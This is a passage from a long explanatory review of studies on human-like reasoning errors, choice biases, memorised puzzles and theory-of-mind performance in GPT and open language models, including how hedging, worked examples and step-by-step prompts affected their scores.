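| text-davinci-002 (FeedME) | 3% | 87% | 10% | 8% | 78% |
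| text-davinci-003 (PPO) | 5% | 80% | 15% | 18% | 72% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 74% | 24% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 88% | 10% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 6% | 26% | 64% |

GPT-1 rarely gave the intuitive wrong answer because it usually didn't understand the question. For example, it answered "a lot" to the problem about the bats. A model has to understand part of a problem before it can make the intuitive error, so a low rate of these errors can mean either very good or very poor reasoning.

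The large improvement came with the chat models. PPO had changed little on the reflection problems, and the 7-point drop in intuitive answers from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 could be chance. RLHF, which Hagendorff and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the improvement in the chat models, is a poor explanation on its own, because text-davinci-003 had already been trained with it and still failed 95% of the reflection problems.

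Practice on similar problems during chat training is a likelier explanation. When the researchers put solved examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003's accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on rate problems after two examples, from 12% to 92% on doubling problems after seven, and from 0% to 78% on price problems after 30. Each type has a shortcut, such as subtracting one day from the total, that a model can learn without the reasoning behind it. The semantic illusions have no shared shortcut, but ten examples still raised accuracy on them from 18% to over 64%. The examples may have shown that challenging the question was an acceptable answer.

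The study did not include the base model davinci, so it can't show whether FeedME made these errors more common. A related paper, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), tested two open base models, BLOOM and LLaMA, which gave the intuitive answer 56% and 63% of the time, so models can acquire the tendency in pre-training. The same paper shows that wording caused many of the errors. When "more than" was removed, text-davinci-003 solved all the price problems, and when "doubles" or "triples" was removed, it solved 98% of the growth problems. Both changes also make the problems easier, but the results show that the model could do the simple arithmetic.

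### What happened when the models could not write out their working

The chat models usually wrote out their reasoning without being told to. GPT-3.5 did so in 97% of its answers to the reflection problems and GPT-4 in about 85%, whereas the earlier models replied with a phrase or a single sentence. Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether writing out the reasoning explained the improvement.

When researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the prompts, text-davinci-003 wrote out its working every time. Intuitive but wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, while other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%. Writing out its working often helped the model avoid the intuitive answer without helping it find the correct one.

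They then told the chat models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it, which stopped both models from writing out their reasoning. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, and its intuitive answers rose from none to 10%. GPT-3.5's overall accuracy did not change significantly, but it fell from 100% to 80% on price problems and rose from 56% to 88% on doubling problems. Writing out the working had evidently lowered its accuracy on the doubling problems, where Hagendorff and Fabi also found calculation errors.

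The chat models solved most of the problems even when they had to answer immediately. They also noticed most of the false assumptions in the semantic illusions without any written reasoning. Written reasoning therefore explains only a small part of their advantage over text-davinci-003.

### Biases in choices and judgements

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, looked for bias by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question. The control version is neutral, and the treatment version adds something that sways people. For each pair, the researchers defined a target option that a biased model should choose more often in the treatment version, and calculated

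$$\text{bias score} = \frac{\text{target choices in treatment}}{N_T} - \frac{\text{target choices in control}}{N_C}$$

where N_T and N_C are the numbers of questions in each version. A model that picks the target 90% of the time in the treatment version and 70% in the control has a score of 0.20. A score of 1 is the strongest possible bias in the human direction, and a negative score is a bias in the opposite direction.

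The **decoy effect** is a change in preference between two options when people see a third option that is clearly worse than one of them. Suppose a buyer prefers a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 to a $350 phone with a rating of 60, then sees a third phone that costs $440 and has a rating of 50. The third phone is both more expensive and lower rated than the $350 phone, so it gives the buyer no reason to switch, but it tends to make people choose the $350 phone. The researchers measured the effect separately for third options that favoured the more expensive of the two original products and those that favoured the cheaper one.

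The **certainty effect** is an extra preference for outcomes that are guaranteed. In the control version, a person chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the treatment version, the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain. Many people choose the $4,000 gamble in the first case and the certain $3,000 in the second. Preferring the certain money can be reasonable for someone who dislikes risk, but switching is inconsistent under the standard theory of rational choice. If u is the value a person places on a sum of money, and winning nothing has a value of zero, then

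$$0.8\,u(4000) > u(3000) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 0.2\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000)$$

because dividing both sides of the first inequality by four gives the second.

**Belief bias** is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, someone might argue that all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the transparent gems might all be of other kinds. The control version uses made-up words such as "zint" and "thade" to remove the influence of belief. The bias scores measure how much more often a model judges an argument correctly when belief points to the right answer than when the words are meaningless. Valid and invalid arguments have separate scores.

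These are the results for the GPT models, with no examples in the prompt:

| Bias | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 (FeedME) | text-davinci-003 (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, expensive target | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Decoy, cheaper target | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Certainty | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

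All five scores rose at each step. The first step is hard to interpret because davinci is not the base model of text-davinci-002, so either the change of base model or FeedME could have raised the scores. The second step is better evidence about PPO. The largest increase in that step was in the certainty effect.

Two families of open models allow a cleaner test of instruction tuning, a form of SFT. Flan-T5 is an instruction-tuned version of Google's T5, and Mistral-Instruct is an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral.

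| Bias | T5 (base) | Flan-T5 | Mistral-7B (base) | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, expensive target | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Decoy, cheaper target | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Certainty | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief, valid arguments | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Nine of the ten scores rose, although two increases were not statistically significant. The exception was Flan-T5 with an expensive target. It chose the expensive product nearly every time even without a decoy, so adding one could not make that choice more common. Tuning without reinforcement learning can therefore increase these biases.

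Itzhak and colleagues also tested GPT-4, with one example in the prompt because it sometimes declined to choose without one. GPT-4 had a lower certainty score than text-davinci-003 under the same conditions (0.20 against 0.43) and slightly lower belief scores. But its score for a decoy with an expensive target was higher (0.38 against 0.00).

### Do the two studies disagree?

The two studies mostly agree about the models they share. In both, text-davinci-003 often made human-like errors. GPT-4 did much better on the reflection problems and had lower certainty and belief scores. The main exception is the decoy effect, where GPT-4 showed more bias.

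The two studies seem to conflict partly because they count different things. Hagendorff and colleagues counted wrong answers, which penalises blind guessing. Itzhak and colleagues counted differences in answers between two versions of a question, so a model that ignores the content can look unbiased. In the decoy experiment, the base model davinci nearly always chose the last option on the list, whatever it was. This is hardly rational, and davinci's near-zero scores on the other biases are not good evidence of careful reasoning either.

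Belief bias can therefore rise and then fall as a model improves. A weak model that guesses would judge half of all arguments correctly whatever words they contain, so its bias score would be zero. A better model might judge 95% correctly when belief helps and 60% when the words are meaningless, for a score of 0.35. A very good model might get 100% and 98% right, for a score of 0.02. Itzhak and colleagues found that accuracy and belief bias rose together across the three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 84%, and less biased than text-davinci-003.

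*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found the later part of this pattern in newer models. Twelve of 14 models were more accurate when logic agreed with intuition than when the two conflicted, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 points. The gap was 47 points for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters but less than one point for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was almost always right in both cases.

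Better reasoning doesn't limit the decoy effect in the same way, because there is no correct phone to choose. Training on solved problems could teach a model to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises without making its preferences between products stable. That could explain GPT-4's mixed results.

The researchers also scored the two kinds of model differently, using the probabilities that base models gave to the listed options and the text that tuned models wrote. A small check on the tuned models gave similar results with both methods. The researchers also gave the base models unrelated examples to show the expected format. Most of the bias scores stayed low, but Mistral-7B's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's score without examples. Tuning may therefore have revealed a certainty bias that the base Mistral-7B already had.

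### Do the biases come from pre-training or fine-tuning?

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this idea by swapping instruction data between two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model three times on each of two datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They then measured 32 biases in every trained model.

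Models should resemble others trained on the same instructions if fine-tuning created the biases, and others with the same base if pre-training did. The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and compared the distances between points. Models with different bases were on average 12% farther apart than models with the same base, while models trained on different instructions were only 4% farther apart than models trained on the same ones. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned showed the same pattern.

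Pre-training mattered more in this experiment, but the modest distances leave much of the variation unexplained. Fine-tuning also had large effects on individual biases. In the original models, fine-tuning moved the belief score for valid arguments from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 and from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo. After the researchers swapped the datasets, most T5 models still had positive scores on this bias and most OLMo models still had negative ones. This suggests that the base model largely determined the direction of the bias that the instructions brought out.

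This is compatible with the 2023 finding that tuned models show stronger biases than their base versions. However, some bias scores changed substantially between random seeds, and OpenAI released only one version of each model, which is a reason for caution about that study's GPT results. The swapping experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show where the extra certainty effect in text-davinci-003 came from.

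Models may pick up these biases partly from text about human behaviour. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two imaginary currencies of equal value and added that people prefer one of them. Both models then favoured that currency too, though less strongly when the choice cost them money. In another experiment, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The more loss aversion a summary reported in people, the more the models showed in their choices, even though the research described it as a bias. But the prompt included an instruction to use only the information provided, so the models may just have been following it. Both experiments changed the prompt rather than the training data, so they show only that models can copy biases described in a prompt.

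### Memorised puzzles

The classic reflection problems and their solutions appear all over the internet. Hagendorff and colleagues changed the objects and numbers, which stops a model from repeating a memorised answer but still lets it reuse a memorised method. A stricter test changes a puzzle so that the memorised method gives the wrong answer.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models solved the originals almost perfectly but did much worse than people on the altered versions, often confidently giving the solution to the original puzzle.

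Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tried a similar approach with 30 riddles and nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick to explain. The table gives accuracy on both versions.

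| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% |
| Average of nine models | 85% | 51% |
| People | 51% | 81% |

The models and the people tended to make opposite mistakes. The models had looked for a trick in 91% of their wrong answers to altered riddles. People did worst on the original riddles, where they often took the question too literally. GPT-5.4's errors on the altered riddles are therefore not especially human-like, although, like people's errors, they come from responding to how a question looks.

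Memorization explains part of the result. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. GPT-5.4 reproduced 30% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

Some of the altered questions still end with "How is this possible?", which could lead a reader to expect a trick, but people did much better with the same wording. A more important limitation is that all nine models answered with extended reasoning turned off and gave only a one-sentence explanation, so GPT-5.4 might do better if it could work through the question first. The experiment also has no results from the base models, so it can't show whether post-training made the models more likely to expect a trick.

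## Why did the chat model do worst on theory-of-mind questions until it saw worked examples?

The chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, did worst mainly because it often answered that a story gave too little information, which the researchers usually marked as wrong. Two worked examples and an instruction to think step by step raised its accuracy from about 50% to 91%, so the low score was poor evidence that it couldn't follow the stories. The researchers suggested that models benefit from such prompts because of RLHF, but models without RLHF also benefit greatly from them on mathematics problems.

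Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Psychologists often test it with false-belief stories, in which something changes while a character is away. To say what the character believes, the reader has to go by what the character has seen rather than what is true.

### The story of Sarah's shoes

Moghaddam and Honey (2023), in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, tested four OpenAI models on 16 short stories, most of them about beliefs. In one, Sarah puts her shoes under her dress on the morning of a school dance and goes shopping. Her sister borrows the shoes and later leaves them under Sarah's bed. The question is whether Sarah assumes her shoes are under her dress when she gets ready. The correct answer is yes, because she doesn't know they have moved.

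The researchers adapted the stories from a set that neuroscientists use to find the brain areas involved in thinking about minds. From the same set, they took 16 control stories about things such as maps and photographs. In one, an architect receives a photocopy of a floor plan with no kitchen door, and someone later adds the door to the original. The reader is asked whether the photocopy shows the door. An out-of-date photocopy is a little like an out-of-date belief, but the reader doesn't have to think about anyone's mind.

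Each model answered every question 20 times in separate sessions, which gave 320 answers for each set of stories. The temperature was 0.4, low enough that answers varied only moderately, and an answer could be up to 150 tokens long. The researchers used four kinds of prompt for the theory-of-mind stories:

- the story and the question alone
- the story and the question, followed by "Let's think step by step"
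- two other stories with worked answers, followed by the story and the question
- the two worked answers and the step-by-step instruction together

In one of the worked answers, Anne makes lasagna in a blue dish and leaves. Ian then eats the lasagna and fills the dish with spaghetti. According to the answer, Anne doesn't know about the spaghetti because she wasn't there, so she doesn't think the dish contains it.

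The table gives the results for the theory-of-mind stories. The scores for the question alone are approximate because they come from subtracting the gains and gaps that Moghaddam and Honey report.

| Model | Latest training stage | Question alone | Worked examples and step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | 68% | No improvement |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO | 63% | 83% |
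| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat tuning | 50% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | Post-training that includes RLHF | 79% | 100% |

The chat model went from last place to second. The step-by-step instruction alone added 6 points to its score, worked examples alone added 25, and both together added 41. Accuracy on the control stories rose with each newer model even without examples, so the chat model was not generally worse at understanding short texts.

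For comparison, 125 people answered 87% of the theory-of-mind questions and 86% of the control questions correctly. They had 18 seconds to read each story and then answered by clicking "yes" or "no". Moghaddam and Honey warn against comparing these scores directly with the models' because the conditions differed. An important difference here is that people could not choose "unclear".

### How far to trust the ranking

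Each model's 320 answers covered only 16 stories, and a model often gave the same answer to a story in every run. Text-davinci-003 got six stories wrong in all 20 runs, including the one about Sarah's shoes, and those six account for nearly all its errors. GPT-4's errors came from four stories, which it answered correctly only 16% of the time.

Repeating a question shows how consistent a model is, but not how it would do on other stories. Moghaddam and Honey based their error bars on the variation between runs, so the bars leave out the larger uncertainty from having so few stories. If a model always gave the same answer to a given story, a score of 65% would have a standard error of about

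$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{16}} \approx 0.12$$

or 12 points. Text-davinci-002's lead over text-davinci-003 was about 5 points, less than the value of a single story. Its lead over the chat model was about 18 points, or three stories.

The four models finished in the same order on eight stories the researchers wrote that require inference but do not involve false beliefs. GPT-4 got all eight right without examples. The worked examples and the instruction again helped text-davinci-003 and the chat model but not text-davinci-002. The chat model's problem was therefore probably with drawing conclusions in general rather than with other people's minds.

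But the models ranked the other way in a different false-belief experiment. According to a summary in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, text-davinci-002 solved 10% of the tasks, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo solved 35%, and GPT-4 solved 90%. The form of the questions may explain some of the disagreement. Moghaddam and Honey point out that most earlier studies asked models for a single word or a choice from a list, which leaves less room to hedge.

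### Answers that the story was unclear

When text-davinci-002 was wrong, it was usually confident and didn't consider other possibilities. It also made more mistakes than the chat model in moving from one step of an argument to the next, and it sometimes invented facts. The chat model's errors usually came from declining to draw a conclusion. Moghaddam and Honey suggest that this caution came from training meant to make the model more careful.

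If only definite answers could be correct, a model's score would be the share of its answers that were definite multiplied by its accuracy on those, as with unreadable answers. Text-davinci-002 rarely hedged, so its accuracy on definite answers was close to its overall score of 68%. The chat model scored 50% overall, so its definite answers would have been equally accurate if they made up about 74% of the total (0.50/0.74 ≈ 0.68), leaving around 85 of its 320 answers inconclusive. If more than that were inconclusive, its definite answers would have been more accurate than text-davinci-002's.

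Moghaddam and Honey did not publish a count of inconclusive answers. But the chat model made about 160 errors, so if most were inconclusive answers, there were more than 80. When it gave a definite answer, it was therefore probably about as accurate as text-davinci-002 or better. This doesn't mean it was as good at the whole test, because it may have hedged on the stories that were hardest for it.

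The scoring rule complicates the calculation because an inconclusive answer sometimes counted as correct. The researchers give two example answers about Sarah's shoes, both saying it is unclear whether she assumes the shoes are under her dress. One adds that this depends on whether her sister told her about moving them, and the researchers marked it correct. The other retells the events and concludes only that it is unclear, which counted as wrong under the same rule.

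The rule gives credit when a model includes the right reasoning as one of several reasonable possibilities. This is defensible because the answer about the sister reflects the fact that Sarah's belief depends on what she has learned. But that answer doesn't resolve the question, and the two replies would be equally helpful to someone who wanted to know where Sarah would look. The chat model's score would rise if both counted as correct and fall if both counted as wrong.

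Moghaddam and Honey report that only a small share of the answers required this kind of judgement, but most of those came from the chat model. Its score, which was the lowest, therefore depended most on how they interpreted the answers. They published the raw answers, so other researchers can apply a different rule.

Some hedging was reasonable because some of the stories allow more than one answer. In one story, George sees Amy's car outside and finds her room quiet and dark, and he knows that she lies down in a dark room when she is sick. The expected answer is that George thinks she is sick, but he might also think she is asleep. In one of the eight additional stories, a cat's owner is leaving for work when the cat knocks over a coffee mug. The question is whether she will find the counter clean when she returns, and she might, because the mug could have been empty.

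### What the worked examples changed

The two examples might have helped by giving the models a line of reasoning to copy. In each, a character misses an event and therefore doesn't know about it. Both examples end in "no", while about half the test questions should have the answer "yes", so a model that copied only the final answer would have been wrong on about half of them.

To check whether the models were copying the argument, Moghaddam and Honey retested GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 on the stories they had failed without examples. They replaced the worked examples about beliefs with examples about maps and photographs, or about everyday consequences, such as what happens when someone takes a roommate's lunch by mistake. Both models improved with every kind of example. The researchers conclude that the examples led the models to answer step by step, which helps with many kinds of question.

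This experiment excluded the chat model because its answers were harder to score. The chat model's improvement may have had a different cause. All the worked examples end with a definite answer introduced by "So, the answer is", so they show the model that it should commit to a conclusion as well as how to reason towards one. The chat model loses many of its points by hedging, so the definite ending may help it more than the reasoning does.

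The small effect of the instruction to think step by step, when given without examples, fits this explanation. The chat model already tended to write out its reasoning, as it did on Hagendorff and colleagues' reflection problems, so the instruction added little. The instruction also didn't mention choosing an answer, which the worked examples showed the model how to do.

Moghaddam and Honey did not test a prompt whose examples gave definite answers without reasoning, which would have separated the effect of the answers from that of the reasoning. They cite research from 2022 in which models still scored poorly on theory-of-mind questions after seeing such examples. That research predates the chat model, so it can't show how much definite answers alone would have helped a model that hedged.

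### Does a model need RLHF to use these prompts?

Text-davinci-002 was the only model in the study not trained with RLHF, and the only one that the prompts didn't help. Moghaddam and Honey suggest that RLHF may have enabled the other models to use the prompts. If this were true of reasoning in general, worked examples should help text-davinci-002 or a base model little on other tests.

Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 and every stage of the GPT-3.5 series examples with and without written reasoning. The table lists the scores without and with the reasoning.

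| Model | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (base) | 18.3% → 60.2% | 52.8% → 71.6% | 68.3% → 62.8% |
| text-davinci-002 (FeedME) | 15.4% → 47.3% | 48.2% → 66.0% | 63.5% → 54.8% |
| text-davinci-003 (PPO) | 15.8% → 59.4% | 51.7% → 69.0% | 65.4% → 64.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, March 2023 (chat) | 39.1% → 78.2% | 51.9% → 63.8% | 66.6% → 67.5% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 45.7% → 92.1% | 70.8% → 84.9% | 83.7% → 82.2% |

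A model doesn't need RLHF to benefit from worked reasoning. Worked reasoning tripled text-davinci-002's score on the GSM8K word problems, and the base model gained about as much as the PPO model. On BIG-Bench Hard, the two models without RLHF gained slightly more than the three with it.

Models can also be prompted to reason step by step without worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added only "Let's think step by step" after a question. They then fed the model's reasoning back to it with a cue for the final answer, such as "Therefore, the answer is". This raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

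The wording of the instruction made a large difference. On MultiArith, the model scored 57.5% with "Let's think" alone and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", about the same as with no instruction. Large models without instruction tuning also improved, including the original GPT-3 and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, whose score on GSM8K rose from 12.5% to 43.0%.

Text-davinci-002 gained nothing on the stories, and Kojima and colleagues found no benefit for it on everyday questions either. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about ordinary situations, its score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. When asked what is necessary for getting in shape, the model reasoned that a person needs exercise, a healthy diet and sleep, and then selected three of the five options instead of one.

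StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, is only an apparent exception. The instruction raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8% by getting answers in a readable form. The lower score is far below what guessing would give. When the researchers used the plain cue "The answer is" in both conditions, the model scored 54.3% without the instruction and 52.3% with it.

Writing out the steps helps most when a problem contains several calculations that a model can't do all at once. Sarah's story needs only one or two inferences, and a model that makes mistakes between steps can still reach a wrong answer. Moghaddam and Honey print one incorrect answer in which the model goes through the events in order, then concludes that Sarah would not assume her shoes were under her dress, since her sister had moved them.

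The suggestion remains plausible in a narrower form, that PPO made written reasoning more useful, or less harmful, on questions that involve little calculation. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 from text-davinci-002 with PPO, and the prompts helped only text-davinci-003 with the stories. On MMLU, written reasoning lowered text-davinci-002's score by almost 9 points but text-davinci-003's by only about 1. However, the 20-point gain on the stories amounts to about three stories out of 16. The base model also lost fewer points on MMLU than text-davinci-002 did, so some of PPO's apparent benefit could be a recovery of what FeedME had weakened.

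### GPT-4 and the faux pas test

GPT-4 hedged much less than the chat model on stories like Sarah's, but it did hedge when the story contained no direct evidence of what a character knew. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 five kinds of theory-of-mind test, including irony, hints and false beliefs. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats. GPT-4 matched or beat people on every test except the one about faux pas.

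In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has moved into a new house and put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. People usually answer no, because a friend would be unlikely to say this if she had known.

GPT-4 correctly answered that the remark would hurt Jill, but it also answered that the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew. GPT-3.5 did even worse, scoring close to zero on almost every story. In nearly all the errors, the model answered that it was unclear whether the speaker knew. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker had known.

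Strachan and colleagues considered three possible reasons. The models might be unable to infer what the speaker knew. They might generate the right explanation but be unable to tell that it was more likely than the others. Or they might identify the most likely explanation but avoid committing to it.

To find out, the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 then answered every question correctly. GPT-3.5 improved greatly, although it missed the faux pas about 9% of the time and sometimes needed a follow-up question. The result supports the third explanation, since the models could pick the likelier possibility once they were asked which was more likely.

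The perfect score could also have come from always answering that the speaker didn't know, because that was the correct answer every time. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael, who was awkward at school and wrote poetry, meets a former classmate at a reunion. In one ending, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poems and says she hopes he won't come. In another, she asks Michael where the bar is, which doesn't show whether she recognises him. In the third, she asks whether he still writes poetry, which suggests that she does.

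GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 changed their answers according to what the speaker's remark implied. Llama 2 had outscored people on the original test, but it didn't distinguish between the neutral ending and the one implying knowledge. Its earlier success may have come from a tendency to answer that people don't know things. The table gives the share of answers that named neither possibility as more likely.

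| What the remark suggests | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker doesn't know | 7% | 0% | 4% |
| Nothing either way | 47% | 0% | 9% |
| The speaker knows | 19% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4 was most often unsure when the story gave no indication of whether the speaker knew, which is sensible. But it also declined to choose in about a fifth of its answers when the remark suggested that the speaker did know, and no person did so. GPT-3.5 had hedged on almost every faux pas question, but when the wording changed it always chose, even where there was no basis for a choice. Its caution therefore depended more on the form of the question than on the strength of the evidence.

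Strachan and colleagues scored answers more strictly than Moghaddam and Honey did, counting only a clear "no" as correct on the original questions. They also tried giving credit when a model mentioned the right explanation as a possibility. GPT-4 sometimes did this, but not often enough to change their conclusions.

GPT-3.5 was almost perfect on the ordinary false-belief test, even though the chat model got only about half of Moghaddam and Honey's stories right. Strachan and colleagues asked where a character would look for an object that someone had moved, so the natural answer was a place. Their stories also followed a well-known pattern, which a model could have learned without tracking anyone's beliefs. When the researchers altered the pattern, for example by making the containers transparent, the GPT models often failed. People also failed on half of these altered stories, so the failures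 alone don't prove that the models lack an ability that people have.

Strachan and colleagues suspect that the hedging came from OpenAI's efforts to stop its models from making things up. They did not test a base model or earlier tuned models, so they could identify what went wrong on the faux pas test but not which stage of training caused it.

### Training models on theory-of-mind questions

Researchers have since used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train small models directly on theory-of-mind questions. With these rewards, calling such a story unclear counts as a wrong answer, whereas in RLHF a cautious answer can earn a high reward if people like it. The experiments can show whether rewards improve this kind of reasoning, but they don't directly explain how OpenAI's models came to behave as they did.

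Many of the questions concern beliefs about beliefs. A first-order question asks where Sally thinks a marble is, and a second-order question asks where Anne thinks Sally thinks it is. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on questions up to the third order, then tested them on fourth-order questions.

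The smallest model's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 24% to 86%. The far larger GPT-4o scored 46%, even with a step-by-step prompt. But the smaller models had almost stopped reasoning in writing. The version with 1.5 billion parameters nearly doubled its score on Hi-ToM, a set of stories about nested beliefs, while its responses became 88% shorter. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone matched or beat reinforcement learning in most cases. The researchers concluded that models may be able to solve these tests without working through what each character believes.

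Sarangi and Salam's *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) found further signs of this in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. After training on Hi-ToM questions of the first three orders, the model scored 73% on first-order questions, 78% on second-order, 87% on third-order and 94% on fourth-order. A model that was tracking beliefs should do worse on more deeply nested questions, as people do. On OpenToM, a set of more varied stories kept out of training, the trained models scored between 57% and 62%, whichever data they had trained on. The untrained model scored 59% with a step-by-step prompt.

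In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) identified a shortcut that could explain the strange pattern. In Hi-ToM, the right answer is nearly always the object's location when the outermost character in the question leaves. A program that follows this rule and ignores everyone else's beliefs gets 95% of all questions right, and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions. The researchers found shortcuts in four of eight popular datasets, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training.

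Zhong and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on datasets in which they had found no shortcuts. They compared reinforcement learning with and without written reasoning, and SFT on the answers. These are the results on OpenToM:

| Training | First-order questions | Second-order questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| SFT on answers | 95.0% | 77.3% | 83.1% |
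| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 92.7% | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, written reasoning | 95.0% | 87.7% | 89.1% |

(The last column also includes questions about characters' attitudes.)

The model trained with reinforcement learning did best only when it wrote out its reasoning first. Otherwise, it did worse overall than the SFT model. Written reasoning helped most on attitude questions, where the reinforcement learning model scored 76% with it and 36% without it. In this comparison, Zhong and colleagues did not include worked reasoning in the SFT examples. SFT might have done better with it, so the results can't separate the benefit of reinforcement learning from the benefit of writing out the steps.

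The written reasoning contained useful information. The researchers removed the final answers from the trained model's reasoning and gave the rest to the untrained model, whose score on OpenToM rose from 46% to 75%. They also changed details in the stories to reverse the correct answer, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". These changes lowered accuracy by 17 points for the model trained with SFT and by 8 points for the model trained with reinforcement learning with reasoning. The second model was therefore more sensitive to the details that determine the answer, though it still missed some of them.

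Training on these cleaner stories carried over only slightly to other tests. A model trained on OpenToM with written reasoning rose from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a set of conversations about characters' thoughts and feelings, while supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to 56.8%. The model trained with written reasoning also gained 9 points on ExploreToM, but this gain is harder to interpret because ExploreToM is one of the datasets with shortcuts. Sarangi and Salam's negative result may be due more to their training data than to reinforcement learning, but there is still little evidence that a small model can learn a general theory of mind this way.

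In about 15% of the remaining errors that Zhong and colleagues inspected, the model reasoned correctly but then chose the wrong answer. Moghaddam and Honey had noticed the same fault in the GPT-3.5 models, where a model can answer wrongly even after working out what a character believes.

### Step-by-step prompts on newer models

A step-by-step prompt has less to add when a model already reasons before it answers, as OpenAI's reasoning models have learned to do. Even for models without such training, the benefit on theory-of-mind tests is uneven. Sarangi and Salam compared a plain prompt with a step-by-step prompt on the untrained Qwen2.5 model:

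| Test | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM, listing who knows something | 29.6% | 43.0% |
| FANToM, false beliefs | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| Hi-ToM, first-order | 49.2% | 65.8% |
| Hi-ToM, third-order | 35.8% | 29.2% |
| OpenToM | 55.3% | 59.2% |
| ExploreToM | 60.5% | 57.5% |

(FANToM consists of conversations that characters join and leave, so that each of them hears only part.)

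The largest gains were on Hi-ToM's first-order questions, which are about one character's belief, and on the task of listing everyone who knew a fact. The prompt didn't help with beliefs nested three deep. The changes on OpenToM and ExploreToM were small enough to be due to chance in tests of a few hundred questions.

More elaborate prompting methods also gave modest gains. Zhong and colleagues tried SimToM, which has the model take a character's perspective before it answers, and AutoToM, which models what the characters probably believe. On OpenToM, these raised the untrained Qwen2.5 model's score from 46% to 50% and 57%, respectively, far below the 89% it reached after training. None of these experiments repeated Moghaddam and Honey's comparison on OpenAI's 2026 models, so the 41-point gain from two examples and a short instruction remains a result about one chat model from 2023.

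## Do later chat models hedge more, or guess more?

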